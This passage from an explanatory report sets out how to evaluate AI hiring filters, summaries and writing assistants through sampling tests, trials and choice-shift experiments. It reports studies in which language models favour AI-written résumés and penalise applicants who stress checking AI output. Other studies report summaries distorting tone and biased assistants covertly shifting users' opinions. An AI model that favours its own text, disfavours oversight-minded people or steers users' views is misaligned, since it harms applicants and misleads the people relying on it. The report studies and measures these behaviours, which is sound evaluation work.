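Suppose the colleague finds 4 suitable people among the 100 rejected applications. The calculation is:

estimated number wrongly removed = 940 × 4 ÷ 100 ≈ 38

Another sample of 100 might have contained two suitable people, or seven, so the estimate needs a range. The usual 95% range is about 10 to 93 people wrongly removed. If the filter had wrongly removed only 10 people, a sample of 100 would contain four or more of them about 2.5% of the time. If it had wrongly removed 93, the sample would contain four or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Totals outside the range would make the result even less likely.

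If the colleague also judges 45 of the 60 passed applications to be suitable, the firm can estimate recall:

estimated recall = 45 ÷ (45 + 38) ≈ 54%

The range of 10 to 93 means recall could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. (In this invented case the true number is 55 and the true recall is 45%, so the sample slightly overstated recall.) Even a range this wide is enough to settle some questions. The firm's old practice of reading the first 200 applications would have found about 20% of the suitable people, so the filter is better even if its recall is only a third. It is still unclear whether the filter beats two recruiters reading for a week.

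The filter may have made mistakes even if a sample of the removed applications contains no suitable ones. If a share *p* of the removed applications is suitable, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no suitable ones is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. This is the basis of the "rule of three", which says that if a sample of *n* contains no suitable applications, the elusion rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For a sample of 100, the limit is 3%, or about 28 of the 940 removed applications.

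| Rejected applications sampled | Suitable people found | Estimated number wrongly removed | 95% range or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 38 | 10 to 93 |
| 300 | 12 | 38 | 20 to 65 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | up to 28 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | up to 9 |

Tripling the sample roughly halves the width of the range but also triples the cost. Hedin warns that when suitable items are very rare, there may be no sample size that is both affordable and informative.

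In *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025) asked several language models from mid-2024 to pick out the papers relevant to their survey from a set of more than 8,000. Humans had already labelled the set, with 88 papers marked as relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash classified 98.65% of the papers correctly but missed 21 of the 88 relevant ones, a recall of 76%. Because it discarded more than 8,000 papers, those 21 made up only about 0.26% of the discards, which is its elusion rate. Someone who checked 200 discarded papers at random would more often than not have found no mistakes.

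The other four models had recalls of 86% to 98%. Joos and colleagues also tried keeping a paper if any of their three best models selected it, and this rule missed only one of the 88. It passed 254 papers to human readers, about twice as many as GPT-4o did, the most accurate single model. The models are now old, but a firm could apply the same rule by running two different filters and reading every application that either one passes.

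### A published check, worked through again

A literature review shows how easily a good check can produce a misleadingly good figure. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on using language models to judge whether software behaves correctly. The searches returned 2,245 distinct records, too many for two people to screen by hand, so a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each title and abstract, with instructions to keep anything it was unsure about. It kept 178 records and removed 2,067.

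The two researchers then screened all 178 records that the model had kept and 207 of those it had removed, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. After settling their disagreements, they decided that 115 of these 385 records belonged in the next round. The model had kept 114 of the 115, so Mughal and Bilal report a recall of 99.1% on the checked set.

The one record it missed was in the sample of removed records. This matters because the researchers checked every record that the model kept but only a tenth of those it removed. Each removed record in the sample therefore stands for about ten, and one miss in the sample suggests about ten in the whole pile:

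recall on the checked set = 114 ÷ (114 + 1) ≈ 99%

estimated recall on all records = 114 ÷ (114 + 10) ≈ 92%

Mughal and Bilal make this projection themselves but don't calculate a new recall figure from it. They estimate about nine further misses among the 1,860 removed records that nobody checked, with a range of roughly 0 to 50. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 69% to 99%. The reported 99.1% is the top of that range and holds for the whole collection only if the unchecked records contain no misses.

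Mughal and Bilal also stratified the sample. They grouped the removed records by the model's reason for removing them and took 10% of each group. Because the percentage was the same for every group, each sampled record still represents about ten removed records and the estimate of 92% does not change. Their range comes from a formula for simple random samples. Stratifying this way usually makes an estimate slightly more precise, but with only one miss the range will be wide whatever the formula. One miss is also too few to show which of the model's reasons were least reliable.

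Mughal and Bilal then ask whether the missing records could change their conclusions, which is a more useful question than whether 92% is good enough. About half of the records that reached the next round qualified for the review, so nine misses would mean about four missing studies. These would not change most of the findings. But in the review, just over half of the studies, 42 of 83, used methods that work without a written specification. If all four missing studies used a specification, the share would fall to 42 of 87, or just under half.

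The people who judge the sample make mistakes too. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined disagreements between researchers and language models in six reviews. In 49 cases a model had dropped a paper that people kept, and the researchers concluded that the people had been wrong in four of those cases. The models' recurring mistakes included dropping papers whose abstracts discussed a topic without naming it and reading some terms too narrowly. One model rejected a study of Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry, though Volvo Trucks develops software.

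A firm should therefore read the suitable applications it finds in the rejected pile as well as count them. If all four come from people who describe the required skill in unusual words, the firm has found a problem it can fix, even though four is too few for a precise estimate.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A sampling test compares the filter's decisions with a reader's opinion of each application. The firm wants to know who would do the job well, but it will never see how the 940 rejected applicants would have performed. If the reader and the filter both overrate applicants from famous employers, they will agree and the test will find few mistakes. If the vendor later retrains the filter on the records of successful employees, the new version will lack evidence about the kinds of people the old one rejected.

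One remedy is to let a few rejected applicants through at random. The recruiter might receive 66 applications instead of 60, with six drawn from the rejected pile and left unlabelled. A single round would reveal little, because six random picks would include a suitable person only about 30% of the time. Over 50 such vacancies, the firm would see 300 rejected applicants, about 18 of them suitable. It could learn faster by drawing more heavily from people who only just missed the cut-off, but its estimate would then have to correct for the uneven sampling by counting someone with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten people.

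The recruiter may still reject these random applicants for the same bad reasons as the filter, and the firm will not find out how they would have done in the job. A stronger design sends applicants straight to a later stage. The economist Bo Cowgill did this in a field experiment at a company hiring software engineers, reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018). Of the applicants an algorithm scored above a threshold, a random group went directly to interview, while human screeners decided about the rest. The interviewers did not know which route each candidate had taken. Candidates whom the algorithm picked but human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both would have picked.

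The result is good evidence that human screeners were discarding strong applicants. It is much weaker evidence about what the algorithm discarded, because applicants below the threshold did not get the same random chance of an interview. To measure the algorithm's omissions, the company would also have had to interview some of those applicants at random.

The other remedy is a trial that compares whole hiring processes. An employer could randomly assign some vacancies to the AI filter and others to its previous method, then compare how the new employees are doing a year later. The employer would not need to know which rejected applicants were good, because a worse filter should lead to worse hires on average. A firm that hires ten people a year would learn little from this, but a large employer or a vendor with many clients could learn more.

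### A trial that could count what it missed

Cases that a filter misses are easier to find in medicine than in hiring, because a cancer that screening misses will usually come to light later. Researchers in Sweden used this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. In the trial, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

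Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this process or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the missed cancers.

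| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI process found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This matters because finding more harmless cancers that never needed treatment would have had drawbacks. Low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, did not increase, but low-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100.

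Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. They correspond to the suitable applicants in the rejected pile. Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and 338 ÷ (338 + 82) gives the 80.5% sensitivity.

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI process if it increased interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

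MASAI tested a combination of changes, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Radiologists saw risk scores as well as the marks. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists examine high-risk scans more closely and be more hesitant to flag low-risk ones. The radiologists did not simply defer to the scores. Their instructions were to call back every woman in the highest risk category except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 38.9% of the women in that category.

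For anyone assessing a hiring filter, the most important detail is that a radiologist read every scan at least once. The AI system decided which scans got a second reader, but it could not remove a scan from human view. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* discusses a more drastic design, "rule-out" triage, in which no radiologist reads the scans that AI rates as very low risk. The Swedish results do not show that this would be safe. The hiring equivalent of MASAI would be a recruiter who skims all 1,000 applications while the AI system chooses which ones get a second reader.

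Other studies found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased cancer detection by about 4%. In a Korean study, detection rose by 13.8% when a single radiologist worked with AI. According to the review, these figures should not be averaged with MASAI's because the studies addressed different questions.

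Results can also change when the vendor updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system on the same kind of scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. An update to a hiring filter could also change who gets through, so the firm should repeat its sampling test after each update.

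### Criteria that nobody chose

The tests described so far estimate how many applicants a filter wrongly removes. A filter may also remove people for a reason that nobody at the firm chose and that no list of requirements would include. Two groups of researchers have looked for such hidden preferences in language models that judge résumés.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write new versions of each, then asked models to choose between versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. After controlling for content quality, the researchers measured a bias of 67% to 82% across major models.

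Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this might affect a shortlist. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

Clearer writing may partly explain why the models favoured AI-written résumés, and employers seem to reward it too. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which help from an algorithm improved job seekers' résumés and led to more hires. But clearer writing is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Xu and colleagues controlled for quality and DeepSeek-V3 also favoured its own résumés over those of other models. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference of that kind, so the evidence that models favour AI-written text over human text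 is stronger than the evidence that each model favours its own text over other models'.

The second study, *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), concerns attitudes to AI. It started with 566 real résumés that did not mention AI. A model rewrote the opening paragraph of each in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one was sceptical, one described using AI without taking a position, and one did not mention it. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking AI output and keeping people in charge of decisions. Seven models then compared pairs of versions of the same résumé, with each pair presented in both orders.

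All seven models preferred every other version to the sceptical one. Mao and colleagues scored each comparison as wins minus losses, as a percentage of all pairs, so a version that won 80 of 100 pairs and lost 20 would score 60. Against the sceptical version, the version that did not mention AI scored between 6 and 62, depending on the model, and the trusting version scored between 42 and 81.

Open enthusiasm for AI did not reliably help, however. When Mao and colleagues compared the trusting version with a neutral one, GPT-4o favoured the trusting version by 37 points, while Gemini 3 Flash favoured the neutral one by 34. Only the penalty for caution was consistent. That penalty could work against a manager hiring an analyst, who may want the very applicant who writes that they always check automated results.

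Both studies probably exaggerate what would happen in a real applicant pool. A model that must choose between two otherwise identical résumés can base its choice on little except the detail the researchers changed. In a more realistic comparison between different candidates, Mao and colleagues found that attitude had a limited effect compared with qualifications. Neither study followed real applicants, and the models Xu and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier. Still, many applicants near a cut-off are almost equally qualified, so a small preference can decide who gets through. If many employers use the same model, it may reject the same people each time.

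The firm can run a similar test on its own filter. It takes 100 applications from around the cut-off, makes a copy of each with only the opening paragraph rewritten by an AI, and runs both versions through the filter. Suppose the result changes for 16 applicants, and in 14 of those cases the AI-written version passes and the original fails. If style made no difference, the changes should go each way about equally often, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time.

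Simple changes can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore who or what had written a résumé and judge only its substance. They also combined a model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. A firm that adopts one of them should repeat the paired test, because a 17% reduction leaves most of the bias in place.

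### Comparing what happens to different groups

A filter can also treat groups of people differently, and the choice of measure affects whether anyone notices. Suppose 600 of the firm's applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and the filter passes 45 from A and 15 from B. That is 7.5% of group A and 3.75% of group B, so applicants from A were twice as likely to reach the recruiter. The difference looks minor in the removal rates, which are 92.5% and 96.25%. Removal rates will always look similar when a filter removes nearly everyone, so the assessor should compare the shares that pass. American regulators have long treated a ratio of pass rates below 80% as a warning sign, and here it is 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

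Unequal pass rates don't show why the groups differ. Perhaps a smaller share of group B had the skills for the job. To find out, the firm can estimate recall separately for each group, using a blind sample of 100 rejected applications from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed by the filter | 45 | 15 |
| Suitable among those passed | 34 | 11 |
| Removed by the filter | 555 | 385 |
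| Suitable in a sample of 100 removed | 4 | 8 |
| Estimated suitable people removed | 22 | 31 |
| Estimated recall | 61% | 26% |

In this example, the filter finds well over half of the suitable people in group A and about a quarter of those in group B. A difference in skills would not explain the gap, because the comparison covers only people the colleague judged suitable. If the filter instead had the same recall for both groups, unequal pass rates would reflect different shares of suitable applicants, and the firm might look at where it advertises.

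These estimates are uncertain too. The 95% range for recall runs from about 38% to 85% for group A and from 16% to 45% for group B. The ranges overlap slightly, so the firm should enlarge both samples before it concludes how large the gap is. It should also check whether the colleague who judged the applications could tell each applicant's group, since a biased judge would distort both figures.

An organisation can run these tests only if it knows who belongs to which group. MASAI had more than 100,000 participants in an area where up to 35% of the target population had an immigrant background. But Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, do not routinely record race or ethnicity, so Hernström and colleagues could not compare how well the AI process worked for different ethnic groups.

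## Measuring how rankings, recommendations and summaries change choices

The recruiter sees match scores for the 60 applications that pass the firm's filter, and the manager sees chatbot-written profiles of the 12 shortlisted candidates. Testing the discarded applications can't show how much these scores and profiles matter, because everyone on the two lists is visible. To measure that, the firm has to change what the AI shows while keeping the candidates the same, and see whether people choose differently.

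### A basic experiment

The firm gives the same 12 files from a past vacancy to several managers and randomly assigns them to groups. One group sees only the files, while a second also sees AI output that favours candidate A, for example by ranking A first. Each manager then picks someone to hire. The choice shift is the share of managers who pick A in the second group minus the share in the first.

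A third group whose AI output favours candidate B would show whether managers generally follow the AI system or were just easily persuaded about A.

An AI ranking can influence choices through both the AI's assessment and the order itself, because people look harder at the top of any list, whoever ordered it. To separate these influences, the firm can show one group the files in random order, another the AI's order without explanation, and a third the AI's order with match scores. For recommendations, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, suggests comparing people who work alone, people who see an AI prediction, and people who see both a prediction and reasons linked to evidence.

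Random assignment matters because people who can choose when to use AI don't choose at random. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiting with and without AI recommendations at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there decide for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seems. Any difference between shortlists made with and without the recommendations may therefore come from differences between the jobs.

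Small experiments will miss all but the largest shifts. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who choose the option without and with the AI output. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no shift and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). For a move from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 385 people per group, and a slightly more exact calculation gives about 390.

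| Choose A without AI output | Choose A with AI output | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 50% | 90% | about 20 |
| 10% | 25% | about 100 |

Few firms have 780 managers available, so each manager could judge several vacancies. But one person's answers tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of answers from different people. With *m* answers per person and a correlation of *r* between them, the firm needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many answers. If each manager judges ten vacancies and the correlation is 0.1, the firm needs 1.9 times as many, or about 740 answers from 74 managers in each group.

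A study can also use fewer participants by having each person decide, see the AI's answer and then reconsider. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked participants whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when a biased AI system disagreed with them, and in 0.3% when it agreed. The second figure is a useful control because it shows how rarely people changed their answers for other reasons. But the firm's recruiter sees the match score before forming a view. People who have committed to an answer may be harder to sway, so this design could understate the influence of the scores.

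### Recommendations about equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased recommendations affect résumé screening. In each round, participants saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. The study had 528 participants and covered 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. Four of the candidates in each round were about equally qualified. Two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The résumés signalled race or ethnicity through names and membership of student and cultural groups. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate or the reverse.

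Each participant did four rounds, the first without AI recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, the recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. To set the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues ran résumés through three real language models and measured how strongly the models favoured White candidates. For some participants, this preference was reversed. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

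| AI recommendations | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI recommendations, participants chose nearly evenly between White and non-White candidates, and their choices with neutral recommendations were not statistically significantly different. When the AI was moderately biased, they favoured White candidates about as often as it did. When the bias was severe, they followed it in roughly 90% of rounds for high-status jobs. The choice shift was 41 points when the AI recommended only White candidates for those jobs.

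The effect on each candidate was smaller than those 41 points. Participants had to pick three people and the AI recommended two, so even someone who followed it completely had to add a candidate it had not recommended. Based on the percentages in the table, a non-White candidate's chance of an interview for a high-status job still fell substantially, from about 75% to 55%, when the AI recommended only White candidates, even though the candidate's qualifications had not changed.

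Four of the candidates were equally qualified, so participants also had no strong reason to disagree with the AI's recommendation. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study does not show whether people would follow an obviously bad recommendation.

Wilson and colleagues found their participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, rather than among professional recruiters. Only some had hiring experience, though experience made no detectable difference. In 15% of the original 2,300 rounds, participants picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were not reading closely. The researchers dropped those rounds and another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended candidates, leaving 1,526. The AI was simulated, and the researchers fixed its recommendations in advance. The round without AI always came first, but fatigue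 or practice is unlikely to explain the results, because choices stayed close to even in the later rounds with neutral recommendations.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably show how much it affected them. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White ones. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed also felt in control of their decisions. Asking the firm's recruiter whether match scores affect her choices is a weak substitute for the experiment, because her answer would reveal only what she believes.

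### Summaries that change the tone

The chatbot's profiles don't recommend anyone, but they could still make a candidate sound better or worse than the application does. Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego measured this kind of change in summaries of product reviews and news interviews. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had a language model label each original text as positive, neutral or negative, and then label its summary the same way. Their measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original's:

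φ = (1 ÷ n) × Σ 1[f_c ≠ f_s]

In this formula, f_c is the label of the original text, f_s is the label of the summary, and the bracket counts as 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. If 200 of 1,000 summaries have a different label from their original text, φ is 20%.

In the first version of the paper, the models changed the label of 21.86% of texts on average. In the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the average rose to 26.42% because two newer models were added, Gemma 3 and a small version of Qwen3, though neither was among the most capable models even at the time. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that these two had changed the label of 27% and 28% of product reviews, and of 42% and 46% of news interviews. Averaging these four figures with the eight from the original models gives 26.42%.

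Some of the changes may not be distortions. In one review, a customer praises a tablet at length, lists its faults and then says he is returning it. The labelling model classified the review as neutral but GPT-3.5's summary, which also mentions the return, as negative. Many readers would say the summary captured the customer's main point. The labels also contain errors. In a check on 500 reviews, they matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If the model mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, it would report a change in about 15% of pairs even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the original four models had rates of 14.5% to 16% on product reviews. The real errors probably overlap, because summaries of hard-to-label reviews may also be hard to label, but labelling errors could still account for a good part of those rates.

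One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use these models at a scale where human summaries are not feasible, so the relevant question is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a website with millions of reviews, but it doesn't apply to the firm, whose recruiter could write 12 profiles herself or forward the applications.

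The team then tested whether a change of tone affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The abstract of the published paper describes the first difference as "32% more likely", but it is 32 percentage points, which means readers of the summaries were about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

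The researchers picked summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so the result shows how much damage an extreme change can do, not the average effect. In the paper's first version, the four models made this kind of change in only about 4% of product reviews. They more often turned a positive review neutral, in 6% to 21% of cases, which would presumably discourage buyers. Most of the models were small, and several were old when the study came out, so the 4% figure may not hold for current systems.

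The experiment also changed length and tone at the same time. Participants read either a full review or a short summary with the wrong tone, so the shorter length alone might have increased sales. A third group reading accurate summaries would have separated the two effects. The firm can include such a group in its own test by giving some managers the applications, some the chatbot's profiles, and others profiles that a careful colleague has checked against the applications.

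### Evidence from shopping and travel sites

TripAdvisor's AI summaries seem to lean the opposite way from those in the San Diego study. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the site's summaries of 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a tone scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

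Part of the gap may come from how Quan and Shen measured it. Their software scores the wording of a text, and a summary that mentions both praise and complaints can score close to 1 if most of its words are positive. The average for individual reviews includes very low scores for reviews by unhappy guests. They also measured only the text, so their study does not show whether anyone booked a different hotel.

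Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, studied bookings in a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries increased purchase rates. They also led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. Knowing less about each hotel but considering more of them could be a sensible trade-off for someone planning a weekend away. A manager choosing one of 12 candidates gains less from it, because all 12 are already under consideration.

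A larger experiment shows that the effect of AI output can differ from one stage of a decision to the next. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, worked with a car-sales site in Asia and randomly assigned 152,634 users to see different review summaries or none. Some summaries gave both strengths and weaknesses, and others only strengths. Some carried a label naming AI or a human editor as the writer.

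When a summary included both strengths and weaknesses, adding the AI label increased requests for a dealer appointment but reduced purchases. At the site's average rates, the reported effects would raise appointment requests by about a fifth and cut purchases roughly in half. Choi and colleagues suggest that buyers trusted AI to have processed many reviews, so they found the strengths convincing enough to justify a visit but the weaknesses harder to ignore when deciding whether to spend about $62,000.

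That explanation is plausible, but the purchase result is based on few sales. Only about one in a thousand product views led to a purchase, and each group bought between 38 and 110 cars. Holtz, who discussed the study at a conference, said its statistical inference had the most room for improvement. He proposed using all the groups together to estimate the effects of the label and the content separately, instead of comparing the groups one by one.

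The firm should measure choices at every later stage of hiring. A flattering profile may get a candidate more interview questions and a warmer welcome, but the candidate may then disappoint a manager who expected more. An experiment that stopped at the shortlist would record a gain for that candidate and miss the later disappointment.

### Assistants that suggest what to write

People also make choices while writing. The manager may use an AI assistant to write up interview notes, and members of the public may use one to answer a government consultation. The assistant's suggestions could affect what they say and even what they think.

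In an influential early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Some used an AI assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

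Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in 2026. The abstract of their paper, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people received biased suggestions as they typed. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Attitudes moved even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than simply reading similar text.

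A log of accepted suggestions would therefore miss part of the influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an opinionated assistant and offers an explanation. Writers normally search their memory for ideas, but when the assistant made suggestions, they spent more of their effort judging and developing those. A writer can reject a suggestion and still think about the topic it raised.

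In all of these experiments, researchers made the assistant take a side. An ordinary assistant without such instructions may still shift opinions in one direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts based on human-written texts. It found systematic shifts; for example, one model's posts were consistently more in favour of a proposal than the original texts. The study measured the posts, so it shows a change in the opinions people would appear to hold. The earlier experiments are still better evidence of changes in their actual opinions.

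Writers don't reliably correct such shifts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The writers came across as more opinionated, competent and positive when they used AI. They objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after the researchers pointed the distortions out. If the firm's manager writes interview notes with AI, later readers may overestimate how certain the manager was about a candidate.

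### Sorting public responses into themes

Governments face a similar problem when they sort responses to a public consultation. The UK government's in-house AI team built a tool for this called Consult. In 2025 the team tried it on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers, which had drawn more than 2,000 responses. Consult proposed a list of themes, officials revised the list, and Consult then assigned responses to the themes. The government compared the output with officials' own analysis and called the results nearly identical.

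Evaluations of this kind often use a figure called the F1 score, which combines the assignments a tool missed with the ones it wrongly added:

F1 = 2 × shared assignments ÷ (tool's assignments + analysts' assignments)

Suppose analysts and the tool each put 200 responses under "cost of licensing", but only 150 responses are in both sets. The tool's F1 score is 0.75, yet a minister would read that 200 people complained about cost either way. An imperfect score can therefore be harmless if the errors cancel out.

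A tool can also score highly despite a serious omission. Suppose analysts make 5,000 assignments, 20 of them to a theme about infected needles. If the tool misses all 20 and gets everything else right, its overall F1 score is 0.998, but the briefing leaves out infected needles entirely. Evaluators should therefore calculate the score for each theme as well as overall, and read the rare themes in full.

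People and the tool could agree perfectly on the assignments even if the themes were wrong. If the tool proposes the list of themes and people use the same list, comparing their assignments won't reveal a missing theme. The evaluation therefore needs some analysts to read a sample of responses and write their own themes before they see the tool's. Analysts who check assignments should not see the tool's answers beforehand. It also helps to know how often two analysts agree with each other, since the tool can't be expected to match both when they differ.

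None of these scores measures how much the tool shifts choices. To measure that, the government could write one briefing from the tool's themes and another from the analysts' themes, give each to a random half of a group of officials, and ask everyone to rank the same policy options. If the two groups' rankings were similar, the differences in sorting would matter much less.

### Where AI help came with less apparent influence

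Academic peer review provides some contrary evidence. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied reviews of papers submitted to major machine learning conferences. They counted a review as AI-assisted if a statistical method estimated that AI had written more than 15% of it. At one conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the scores in AI-assisted reviews matched the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human-written reviews. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human reviews remained more influential.

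According to the figures, AI-assisted reviews did not dominate the decisions, but agreement with a decision is a poor measure of influence over it. AI-assisted reviewers gave weak papers higher scores than other reviewers did. If the conference rejected those papers, generous reviews would match its decisions less often, even if the people deciding gave every review equal weight. This seems to have happened with middling papers, where about 92% of the mismatches came from AI-assisted reviews that favoured accepting papers the conference then rejected.

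At the next stage of review, AI assistance was associated with more favourable decisions. Senior researchers called area chairs read the reviews and write a metareview, which sums up the arguments and recommends a decision. By 2025, up to 49% of ICLR metareviews showed significant AI involvement. Among papers with similar review scores, those with AI-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to a 55% chance instead of 50%.

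This could mean that AI made area chairs more generous, or that they turned to AI more often after deciding to accept a paper. To see what a model would do alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write metareviews for 230 papers. It recommended accepting 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%, so the area chairs were not simply copying recommendations like these. They may have asked AI only to write up decisions they had already made. If so, AI had little influence on the result, however much of the text it wrote.

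### Whether the shift improves decisions

A choice shift shows that AI output affected people, but it doesn't show whether they chose better or worse. If the match score draws a recruiter's attention to an excellent candidate she would have skipped, the shift is the benefit the firm paid for, and a shift of zero would mean the software wasn't helping recruiters choose better candidates.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) shows that AI advice can improve decisions. It tested 3,793 adults in the UK and the US on four well-known errors of judgement, such as sticking with a bad plan because of the money already spent on it. Participants had no AI advice, could click to see it, saw it automatically, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice reduced some errors, but the effect depended on the type of error and the design of the advice.

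Field studies of hiring suggest something similar. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an online labour market where algorithmic recommendations helped employers fill more vacancies. It also cites a study of 15 firms that used job tests, in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to the test results made worse hires on average. The review cautions that such results do not establish that less human discretion is always better or that a language model's assessment is valid.

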